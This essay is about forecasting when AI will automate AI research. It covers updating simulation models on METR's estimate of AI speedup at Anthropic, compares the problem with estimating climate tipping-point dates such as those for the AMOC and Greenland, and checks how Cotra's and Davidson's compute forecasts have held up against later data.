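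Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that its progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue this. Recent additions to the set of unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### Filtering the AI Futures Model

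Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Taking 80% of the 0.9 increase in the 1.9 figure gives about the same number.) Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from the AI Futures Model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

They kept the model and its parameter distributions and discarded every simulated history that didn't match the 1.7. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, with L equal to 1 for histories that match and 0 for the rest. If 4% of 10,000 simulated histories match, 400 remain. In the remaining histories, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

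The simpler extrapolations in the same update gave later dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

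The filtered model's date is earlier partly because AI in the surviving histories usually had better research taste by September 2026, about equal to a median human researcher's. In the model, further automation also speeds up progress, an effect the simple methods mostly leave out.

When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. Many histories that matched only the November figure had reached a high speedup gradually, or through faster growth than the two figures together would suggest. Adding the May figure favored histories with slower growth, which changed which explanation of the surprise fit the data.

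All the forecasters ended up expecting the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

### Whether to filter or to change the model

An outcome that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% sure that the model's structure was sound, and thought the observed speedup had a 30% chance under a model with the missing pieces. Seeing the speedup raises the probability that the structure is wrong from 10% to 45%. Filtering alone can't reflect this, because every surviving history has the old structure.

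If the speedup had a cause that the model leaves out, the filter will keep histories in which something the model includes, such as unusually good research taste, caused it instead. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposed one such cause, faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli used, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

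Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concluded that accounting for the extra R&D compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If total progress doubled, AI's contribution is then below 1.5, and forecasters should filter simulated histories on that number instead of 1.7. But the extra compute would be partly a consequence of AI, since AI made it worth buying. Whether to count it as AI's contribution depends on whether the simulated histories already let experiment compute respond to AI.

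The size of the labour speedup is another check. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated it by working backwards from METR's result. Because training compute supplies part of all progress, doubling the overall rate of progress with no change in compute growth requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If experiments and labour matter about equally, the labour speedup must be the square of the algorithmic speedup. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimated a labour speedup of 4 to 9 times, then raised it to about 10 because discoveries get harder as research proceeds. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a speedup of about 12 times.

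Tadepalli doubted that researchers had become so productive. Under the same kind of model, even a sevenfold speedup implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speedup of about 1.3. The two companies may differ, and OpenAI's researchers were comparing frontier AI with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too large to ignore, and a forecaster who filters on METR's estimate implicitly accepts a figure near the upper end.

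METR's estimate was also uncertain, and a strict filter, which keeps only the simulated histories that match it, ignores that uncertainty. Suppose the speedup is about 1.2 in 80% of the histories, about 1.4 in 16%, and 1.7 or more in 4%. Suppose also that METR's findings were four times as likely under a speedup of 1.4 as under 1.2, and ten times as likely under 1.7. The updated probabilities are then 43%, 35% and 22%. Despite fairly strong evidence for it, a speedup of 1.7 or more remains the least likely of the three because so few histories contained it to begin with, whereas the strict filter would give it a probability of 100%.

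Mowshowitz did not find the result surprising and thought that anyone making a major update had probably made a mistake earlier. Six weeks before, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the published description of Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who had accounted for that estimate should have updated less in November, since much of the underlying data was the same.

Tadepalli also found people's updates suspiciously asymmetric. A forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the evidence. Suppose they give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If they would raise that to 90% after an outcome they consider 4% likely, they should lower it to 17% after any other outcome. Each month without a startling speedup should therefore have moved forecasters slightly towards later dates.

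The best course is to do both. Filtering the old model shows what it implies given the surprise, and the forecaster can then check whether the surviving histories also fit observations not used in the filter. The May condition was such a check, and it changed the answer. If the surviving histories fit badly, the forecaster should add the missing causes and divide the weight between the old and new models according to how well each predicted the evidence. Matching the surprise is not enough to justify a new model, because almost any forecaster can find a structure that makes a recent event look likely. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. They weighed the filtered result alongside the simple extrapolations instead of adopting it.

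Tadepalli pointed out that METR had studied the automation of AI research, which provides little evidence about how quickly an automated researcher would lead to AI that beats top experts at everything. If the later threshold is modeled as the earlier one plus a gap, evidence that lowers the estimate of the earlier threshold also lowers the estimate of the later one, but the gap stays as uncertain as it was. Someone who thinks the gap is wide, perhaps because data from outside AI research is hard to collect, could fully accept METR's estimate and still expect the later milestone to take many years.

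## Comparing with tipping-point thresholds in climate science

Climate scientists face a similar forecasting problem. Above some level of global warming, the Greenland ice sheet would keep shrinking until most of it was gone. Scientists can measure the warming as it rises, but they are uncertain where that threshold is and therefore when warming will cross it.

A climate tipping point is the amount of warming beyond which a change in part of the climate keeps itself going, usually even if the warming stops. As Greenland's ice melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Large changes can also happen without a tipping point. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) doubt that Arctic summer sea ice has one, because its feedback is too weak to sustain the loss without further warming.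 They still expect ice-free Septembers to become common beyond 2 °C of warming and permanent around 3 °C.

An AI capability threshold is more like that 3 °C figure for sea ice. Forecasters choose a level of performance and estimate when a rising curve will reach it, but the curve doesn't have to change at that level. The feedback in takeoff models, where AI speeds up AI research, is closer to a real tipping point.

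### Asking experts for a range of probabilities

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, surveyed 52 experts between October 2005 and April 2006. The main questions covered the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Amazon rainforest and El Niño. Experts chose the systems they knew about and estimated the probability of triggering a major change in each under three warming paths up to 2200. Nine declined to give any probabilities, which left 43.

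Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability. If a bet pays $1 when the world triggers the melting of Greenland's ice sheet, someone who gives this a 30% probability would buy the bet for less than 30 cents or sell it for more. Someone whose lower and upper probabilities are 10% and 60% would buy only below 10 cents, sell only above 60 cents, and do neither in between. An interval from 0% to 100% means complete ignorance.

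The questionnaire was designed to keep experts from settling on a narrow range too quickly. They first said whether triggering the change was more likely than not, then which verbal descriptions of probability didn't fit their beliefs, and finally gave a lower and an upper probability. A third of the resulting intervals covered at least half the probability scale. The lower probability was zero in 71% of answers for low warming, but in only 10% for high warming.

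Kriegler and colleagues then combined the answers of the experts who knew most about each system. They had no good way to tell whose judgement was best, so besides an equal weighting, they let each expert's weight vary from zero to double and took the lowest average this allowed. That roughly amounts to averaging the lower half of the answers. With four lower probabilities of 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%, equal weights give 25% and the more cautious rule gives 5%. Applied to the survey, the two rules gave these lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes:

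| Warming above the level of 2000 | Equal weights | Most cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| Over 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The upper bounds were nearly all 100%, so the survey is evidence against dismissing the risk but provides almost no upper limit on it. The participants were volunteers and may have been more worried than their colleagues. Asking about a specific disaster can also lead people to give it some probability, although participants could enter a lower bound of zero if they doubted it.

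This design would suit AI thresholds. A survey could replace the warming paths with three amounts of effective compute and ask respondents for lower and upper probabilities that each amount would be enough to reach the capability.

### Ranges from models and past climates

Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated thresholds from published research instead of a survey. They drew on more than 200 studies, according to Naturpress' *Climate tipping points could lock in unstoppable changes to the planet* (2022). Each best estimate was either a figure several studies agreed on or one from a study they considered especially reliable.

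| Part of the climate | Best estimate (range) | Confidence in the threshold | Time to complete the change (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8 to 3) | High | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1 to 3) | High | 2,000 years (500 to 13,000) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C (1.4 to 8) | Low | 50 years (15 to 300) |

Three models of the Greenland ice sheet put its threshold at about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7 °C of warming. Another found no threshold for complete collapse, although some ice loss became irreversible beyond roughly 2 to 2.5 °C. Geological records indicate that the ice sheet probably collapsed during a long warm period when temperatures were more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels.

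More research hasn't always narrowed the ranges. The field's original shortlist of tipping points put the thresholds for both West Antarctica and the Atlantic circulation at 3.5 to 5.5 °C. The West Antarctic range has since moved down to 1 to 3 °C, and the Atlantic range has more than tripled in width.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues call a crossing "possible" above the bottom of a range and "likely" above the best estimate. These labels don't define a full probability distribution. If every temperature in Greenland's range is equally probable, 1.5 °C of warming has a 32% chance of crossing the threshold. If 1.5 °C is the median, the chance is 50%. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* (2018) assumed a lognormal distribution for Greenland's threshold, then tried a uniform one from 1 to 4 °C. The probability of crossing changed with the shape of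 the distribution.

Crossing one tipping point can also make another more or less likely. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) therefore simulates the two ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon together. For each temperature path, it runs the simulation with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interactions, and the risk is the share of runs in which at least one of the four systems tips. AI takeoff models also use simulation because passing one threshold changes when AI reaches the next.

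### Learning from temperatures already reached

Some economists have modeled a planner who learns about a climate threshold as the world warms. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, assume that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far, T, and an upper limit of 4.27 °C. If the temperature then rises to a new high T′ below that limit, the chance of crossing the threshold on the way is

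h = (T′ − T) / (4.27 − T).

If warming from T to T′ doesn't trigger a tipping point, the planner rules out a threshold in that range and spreads its probability over higher temperatures. Starting from about 0.7 °C in 2005, another 0.1 °C of warming carries a risk of about 3% of crossing the threshold. Once the world has safely reached 3 °C, the next 0.1 °C carries a risk of 8%. Forecasters truncate a log-uniform distribution over compute in the same way.

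Lemoine and Traeger chose the upper limit to make the expected threshold 2.5 °C in 2005, and they call such distributions "guesstimates". The risk from the first 0.1 °C is 4.4% with a limit of 3 °C and 1.2% with a limit of 9 °C. Probability above the highest temperature the world ever reaches has the same effect as probability that no threshold exists. If warming peaked at 3.33 °C, as in their baseline without tipping points, 27% of their distribution's probability would lie above the peak.

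The rule assumes that the planner notices a crossing at once. In *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the published version of the model, the policymaker learns from the system's response in each period. Liski and Salanié object in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026) that this fits most real cases badly. Greenland, for example, may have passed its threshold in the 1970s, but no one can tell yet. Liski and Salanié call the probability that past warming has already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy of the past".

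Suppose a planner originally gave a 30% chance that the threshold lay below some temperature, which the world reached 20 years ago and hasn't exceeded since. Suppose also that the catastrophe follows a crossing after a random delay, with the same chance of ending each year. If the delay averages m years and nothing has happened yet, the legacy is

0.3 × e^(−20/m) / (0.3 × e^(−20/m) + 0.7).

If the delay averages five years, the legacy is below 1%, so treating that temperature as safe is nearly right. If the delay averages 100 years, the legacy is 26%, and the planner has learned very little from twenty years without a catastrophe. The legacy also depends on the path of warming. It is larger after a rapid recent rise than after the same rise long ago, because the catastrophe has had less time to appear.

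### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. The salt helps the water sink, which keeps the circulation going. Rain and melting ice dilute the salty water, and enough fresh water could make the circulation collapse. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses historical sea surface temperatures to estimate when this might happen.

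Their method relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from disturbances. Its fluctuations then become larger, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. A standard equation for this kind of system is

dx/dt = −b(x² − α),

where x is the state of the circulation, b sets how quickly it responds and α measures the distance to the tipping point. The circulation settles at √α, and after a small disturbance it recovers at the rate γ = 2b√α. When α falls to zero, the stable state disappears. If α falls in a straight line over time, γ² does too, so a researcher can extend that line to zero and read off a date.

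Small measurement errors can greatly change the predicted date. Suppose, as an invented example, that measured γ falls from 1 to 0.8 over a century. Then γ² falls from 1 to 0.64, and at that rate it would reach zero about 180 years later. If γ had really fallen only to 0.9, it would take about 430 years, and if γ hadn't fallen at all, there would be no predicted date.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted the equation directly to the temperature data, and their preprint put the collapse around 2057 if emissions continued as usual. The published range was 2025 to 2095, according to beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025*. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledged that about 150 years of data only "marginally" met the conditions for an early warning. In August 2025, *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) fixed a code error that changed the estimated date by eight years.

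Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argued that the method couldn't support a tipping date. They applied it to 10,000 simulated records from a system with no tipping point, and it predicted a date every time. A simpler method, based on how closely successive measurements resemble each other, wrongly predicted a date in about three quarters of cases.

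They also questioned the straight-line assumption. The logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration has risen roughly linearly since 1850, but it would keep doing so only in an extreme scenario with rapidly growing fossil fuel use. A straight line also can't represent the effect of air pollution, which has probably slowed the weakening of the circulation in recent decades.

Another problem is that early measurements of sea temperature were sparse, and the statistical methods researchers use to fill the gaps can create an artificial rise in variability. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the Ditlevsens' method to other temperature datasets for the same part of the ocean, the predicted dates ranged from the 2000s to the 3000s. Other temperature patterns that scientists use to track the circulation extended the range past the year 4700 and sometimes gave no date.

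The circulation may still be at risk of tipping. The Ditlevsens' method performed best of the three tested when the simulated data matched its assumptions. Ben-Yami and colleagues also accept that the observations show a significant loss of stability, even after allowing for errors in the data. But those errors widen the range of estimated tipping dates to between 2050 and infinity, so the evidence supports a warning about tipping much better than a prediction of when it will happen.

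Later work has added more support for the warning than for the predicted date. A follow-up to the Ditlevsens' estimate, *Fingerprinting the AMOC and predicting a collapse*, extracts the signal shared by several temperature patterns, which addresses the complaint about relying on one pattern but not the one about the straight line. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a complex climate model and found a warning sign in how the circulation moves fresh water across the southern edge of the Atlantic. By that measure, the real circulation is heading towards tipping. The usual statistical signs depended on which years before the simulated collapse the researchers analysed.

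*Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* (2025) uses shells as a longer record and reports two periods of lost stability. The earlier one didn't lead to a collapse of the overturning circulation, which is another reason not to predict a collapse date from such signs. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations* (2025) reports that the main climate models generally show no collapse this century. The review also cites an estimate that detecting a decline with 90% confidence requires 29 to 67 years of direct measurements. These began only in 2004, so detection would take until some time between 2033 and 2071.

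### Degrees and powers of ten

Climate thresholds look far better known than AI thresholds, since their ranges span a few degrees instead of many powers of ten. The gap is just as large when both are measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). Warming rises roughly with the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, and the climate model that Lemoine and Traeger adapted assumes 3 °C of long-run warming per doubling. So Greenland's range of 2.2 °C is about 0.2 OOM of carbon dioxide, and the Atlantic circulation's 6.6 °C is about 0.7 OOM. In the bell-curve version of Cotra's mixture, the 10th and 90th percentiles are more than 11 OOM apart.

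Effective compute grows much faster than the world warms. According to Armstrong McKay and colleagues, under 2021 policies warming would rise from about 1.1 °C to 2.6 °C by 2100, or roughly 0.2 °C a decade.

| Threshold | Width of the range | Growth of the input | Years to cross the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 2.2 °C | 0.2 °C a decade | 110 |
| Atlantic circulation | 6.6 °C | 0.2 °C a decade | 330 |
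| Transformative AI, Cotra's mixture | over 11 OOM | 1.03 OOM a year | over 11 |

This comparison is rough because the climate figures are full ranges, while the AI figure leaves out 10% of the probability at each end. Compute growth may also slow, which would spread the AI dates further apart. Still, a narrow range of thresholds can give a wide range of dates when the input changes slowly.

A better estimate of the warming trend would help more for the Atlantic circulation than for Greenland. The range of warming expected by 2100 implies that the estimated pace could be off by about half. Greenland's best-estimate threshold is only 0.4 °C above the warming of 2022, so that error amounts to 0.2 °C, compared with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C for the threshold if it is spread evenly over its range. The Atlantic circulation's best estimate is 2.9 °C above the warming of 2022, so the same error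 amounts to about 1.5 °C, compared with a standard deviation of 1.9 °C for its threshold. Greenland is therefore closer to the AI case, where uncertainty about the threshold dominates.

### Evidence about each threshold

Climate researchers can run a physical model of an ice sheet at different temperatures and see when it collapses. They also have records of earlier collapses. The Atlantic circulation has switched abruptly several times, and WCRP, an international climate research programme, describes temperature swings of 10 to 15 °C within a decade. Those switches happened during ice ages, so they are better evidence that the circulation can tip than evidence of how much warming would tip it today.

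AI forecasters have no model that derives the ability to run a research laboratory from an amount of compute, and no past case of an AI gaining that ability. Scaling laws predict how well a model will predict text, not whether it can run a laboratory. The closest substitutes for past cases are small abilities, such as three-digit addition, and the evolution of human intelligence, but these differ from running a laboratory more than an ice-age ocean differs from today's.

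AI forecasters have an easier job in other ways, because developers can test a new model within weeks. If an input grows steadily and the threshold is spread evenly over its scale, the range that the input has passed but people have not yet tested is about the growth rate times the average delay. For AI, this range is about 1 OOM if effective compute grows by 1.03 OOM a year and drawing out a capability takes a year. For Greenland, even a 1,000-year delay at 0.2 °C a decade gives 20 °C, far more than the whole threshold range. If only a finished collapse counted as evidence, its absence would rule out almost no thresholds. Truncation therefore suits AI better than Greenland, at least for abilities that developers test and disclose.

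Early-warning signs have a firmer theoretical basis in climate science than in AI. The equation for critical slowing down relates a system's recovery rate to its distance from a tipping point, although researchers can rarely be sure that it applies. No comparable theory relates a programmer's speedup from AI to the compute still needed for full automation. However, developers can measure such speedups repeatedly across many AI models, whereas oceanographers can study only one Atlantic Ocean.

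The Atlantic dispute also suggests a test for AI forecasts. The time-horizon model that titotal criticised had a weakness similar to that of the Ditlevsens' method, because its faster-than-exponential curve gave a finite date from any starting horizon. Forecasters could run such a model on simulated progress that levels off below the required ability. If the model still gives a date, that date comes from the assumed curve, and similar real data can't confirm it.

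### Whether the scale means anything

Global average temperature is only a stand-in for local conditions, even though temperature physically causes ice to melt. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that the Atlantic circulation responds to fresh water and the Amazon to the length of its dry season, and nobody has shown that freshwater input or dry-season length changes in proportion to global temperature. The Amazon's threshold also depends on deforestation. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold at about 3.5 °C without counting deforestation, and probably lower with it. Similarly, more compute to run a model can lower the training compute that a capability requires.

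Effective compute is a less well-defined scale than temperature. Unlike two thermometer readings, which can't both be right if they differ by a degree, two measures of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold and both be correct for their own tests.

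## Checking published distributions against later events

Nobody has built transformative AI, so nobody can yet say whether Cotra put the threshold in the right place. The growth rates she assumed are easier to check, because there are now several years of data on spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress.

The absence of transformative AI so far is a weak test of published distributions. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 summary, Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Its absence in late 2026 fits that forecast and most others. In the earlier bell-curve example, the chance of arrival by the start of 2030 was 5% with slow growth and 29% with fast growth. If the capability hasn't arrived by then, the odds shift towards slow growth by a factor of only 1.3 (0.95 / 0.71). If it has, they shift towards fast growth by a factor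 of nearly 6. Both versions use the same threshold distribution, so either result would mostly be evidence about growth.

AI gains new intermediate capabilities every year, and these could provide more tests. But Cotra's framework predicted little about them beyond a rough comparison between the models of 2020 and the brains of bees and mice.

### Forecast and observed growth

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Most of the comparison also applies to Cotra's model, and Scott Alexander used it in a February 2026 retrospective on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

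| Growth per year | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and data centres | 2.1-fold | 1.9-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35-fold |
| Length of training runs | left out | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The totals and the algorithm figures come from Alexander. The forecast for FLOP per dollar comes from Cotra's assumption that prices halve every 2.5 years, and Crox took the observed figure from Epoch AI. Epoch AI also measured the growth in run length, with a 90% interval of 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold. Each spending figure is the total divided by the other factors.

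On a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the totals, and run length for nearly a third. Spending and prices slightly reduce the gap. The error in algorithmic progress is a factor of 2.3 a year, which compounds over ten years to a factor of more than 4,000, or 3.6 orders of magnitude.

The accuracy of the spending forecast depends on what counts as spending. The growth formula in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy has no separate factor for run length. But a run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much, so if spending means dollars per run, the spending row should include growth in run length. Observed growth in that row is then about 2.7-fold, while the default settings of Davidson's online model imply about 1.9-fold.

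The forecast total is also doubtful. Alexander gives the same figure, 3.6-fold a year, for the observed growth of physical compute, so he may have copied the wrong number. Crox puts the forecast in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold. Starting from mid-2020, growth of 2.5-fold a year crosses 12 OOM in late 2050, close to Cotra's published median, while 3.6-fold crosses it in early 2042. The higher figure is therefore too fast as an average for Cotra's whole forecast, in which growth slowed after 2025, and the earlier examples that used it put her dates too early.

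The observed rate of algorithmic progress isn't settled either. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining and uses data that end in 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training and finds 16-fold to 60-fold progress a year. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, so it measures how fast the compute needed to catch up with the frontier is falling, which may be faster than progress at the frontier itself. Some advances also let models do new kinds of work, which is hard to express as a reduction in the compute needed for an old benchmark. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes changes that made long inputs practical by reducing the memory they need.

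It is also too early to count the spending forecast as correct. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Cotra expected spending on the largest run to double only every two years after 2025. Company totals include much more than the largest run, but a gap this wide suggests that she forecast too little growth.

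### What the corrections do to the date

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 for AGI with Epoch AI's numbers, compared with 2043 originally. But Crox had changed the threshold as well as the growth rates. Crox started from the online model, whose default settings give 2040:

| Change to the online model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | late 2034 |
| Requirement cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 |
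| Both | late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is Crox's mean estimate. The separate scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035.

Crox got the lower requirement by estimating that the best models of late 2024 had about 10^27 effective FLOP and could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, then using the spacing of Davidson's thresholds to extrapolate to 100%. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and admitted that the estimate was hard to base on data. The lower requirement moved the date by eight years, more than the faster growth did, so the model's agreement with current forecasts depends on this estimate as well as on the corrected growth rates.

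Alexander thought Cotra's choice of anchors mattered little. The next table tests this by using only one anchor at a time, with Cotra's median for each and simple division, starting from 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020.

| Anchor kept | 2.5-fold growth | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10^28 FLOP | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon, 10^31 | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10^34 | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
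| Long horizon, 10^38 | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution, 10^41 | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the forecast growth rates, replacing the medium horizon with the short one brings the date forward by six to nine years. Keeping the medium horizon and correcting the growth rate brings it forward by nine to 18 years. Alexander was right that growth was the bigger problem, but the choice of horizon also mattered. He was also right that correcting the algorithmic estimate alone would have helped a lot, since it gives 2033 or 2035 with the medium horizon.

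Only the lifetime anchor's corrected date has passed. We can't judge from events so far whether the medium horizon was a good choice.

Alexander also points out that Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. This compares her forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong. When a commenter at Astral Codex Ten objected that the prediction hadn't failed yet, Alexander agreed that calling it wrong was a judgement call, but said the estimate of algorithmic progress behind it was known to be wrong and Cotra had since changed her mind. Another commenter thought 10% by 2031 was reasonable for someone who couldn't have known that ChatGPT would set off an investment boom. Alexander replied that Cotra had predicted the size of 2025's largest model almost exactly, so she had in effect expected the boom.

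### Whether the answer came first

One commenter suggested that social pressure had largely determined the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do, not of deliberate deception. As evidence, they noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed it largely to thinking and conversations rather than events. They acknowledged that the revision came before ChatGPT's release, after which opinion shifted much more.

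Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom in choosing the figure for algorithmic progress, and that rounding Hernandez and Brown's result up instead of down would still have given a date far too late. The arithmetic supports him, since using the study's 16-month halving time without Cotra's downward adjustment shortens the wait by only about a fifth, while using the observed growth in effective compute shortens it by roughly half.

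But the commenter pointed out that Cotra's revision listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. She could have made some of them in 2020, and a careful forecaster could have defended any date from 2032 to 2058. The short horizon combined with Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted figure gives 2032 or 2036, depending on which forecast total is right, and the long horizon with her own growth rates gives 2047 or 2058.

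Kokotajlo put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got an early median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions, and he credits the report as one of the main things that moved him from around 2050 to around 2030. Both can be partly right, since a model can change someone's mind and still be flexible enough to support almost any view.

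A reply to Alexander on LessWrong rejects the method more broadly. It accepts rough estimates made by multiplying several guesses if each is off by only about a factor of two, since five such errors usually combine to less than a factor of five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the product. The reply gives the evolution anchor, most of which comes from nematodes, as an example. It compares Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast includes both the end of the world and the arrival of generous aliens, and says that nobody should trust the middle of such a forecast just because the extremes cancel. This is a fair objection to treating a stable median as evidence, but it is weaker against using the evolution anchor as a rough upper bound.

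The reply also credits Yudkowsky with a better forecast, because letting models reason at length before answering was the kind of new method he had expected to upset Cotra's calculation. Yudkowsky said in the comments that he had meant such methods. He had written at the time that even a small change within deep learning would be enough if it reduced the compute required faster than by half every two years. However, Ho and colleagues found that algorithms had already been improving nearly three times that fast, halving the compute required every 8.4 months, in pretraining data that ended before reasoning models appeared. Cotra's growth rate was therefore wrong even without the new method. It's also too early to say that Yudkowsky was more accurate about dates, since the closest the 2022 summary comes to a number is a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

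The suspicion of steering is very hard to test, as the commenter who raised it conceded. But Cotra published her inputs separately, so readers can score each one regardless of her motives. She did fairly well on prices and badly on algorithms. These results do little to support the corrected date, because by 2025 everyone knew which input had failed and roughly what date informed people expected. A model with this many adjustable inputs could probably have matched another date just as well.

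A better test is to correct the model, then check its next predictions without changing it again. In Crox's central scenario, AI could do more than 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 but barely sped up overall progress in 2026 or 2027. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's findings at Anthropic as a 1.7-fold speedup, which suggests that this scenario was too slow for at least one company. Crox's aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, was almost certainly too fast.

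### Checks for judging a new model

Readers of a new forecast can first check whether the growth rates, like the threshold, have distributions, which should cover future changes as well as errors in measuring the past. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their longest economical length, about nine months, by around 2027. If nothing replaces that source of growth, the rate will fall from 10.7-fold a year to about 7.6-fold. Algorithmic progress could slow too. Alexander attributes Cotra's low figure partly to her source, which measured progress on an easy task where researchers had already made the easiest gains. When a commenter asked whether progress on harder tasks would eventually slow in the same way, Alexander wasn't sure.

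The model should also vary related inputs together. A commenter suggested giving algorithms their own "willingness to spend" factor, because an AI boom pays for researchers and experiments as well as data centres. Suppose physical compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year and algorithms by 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 10th and 90th percentiles for the time to cross 12 OOM are 3.7 years apart if the two rates vary independently, and 5.4 years apart if they rise and fall together.

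Anyone who corrects the speed of algorithmic progress also has to decide which year to count it from. Schneider-Joseph objected in Astral Codex Ten that little in Cotra's comparison of machines with brains was specific to 2020. If her threshold described the algorithms of 2015, five years of progress at threefold a year would put the threshold for 2020 algorithms 2.4 OOM lower.

Forecasters should publish intermediate predictions with dates and ranges, such as the FLOP and cost of next year's largest training run, the best score on a capability index and how much AI increases programmers' productivity. If a forecaster gives well-calibrated 80% intervals for ten independent quantities, five or fewer of the results will fall inside them only 3% of the time, so a score that low is good evidence of overconfidence. But a single investment boom could push several quantities out of range at once,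 so ten misses may be only as strong evidence as two or three independent ones. Predicting the share of research tasks AI can do also requires an agreed way to measure that share, which Crox's scenarios lacked.

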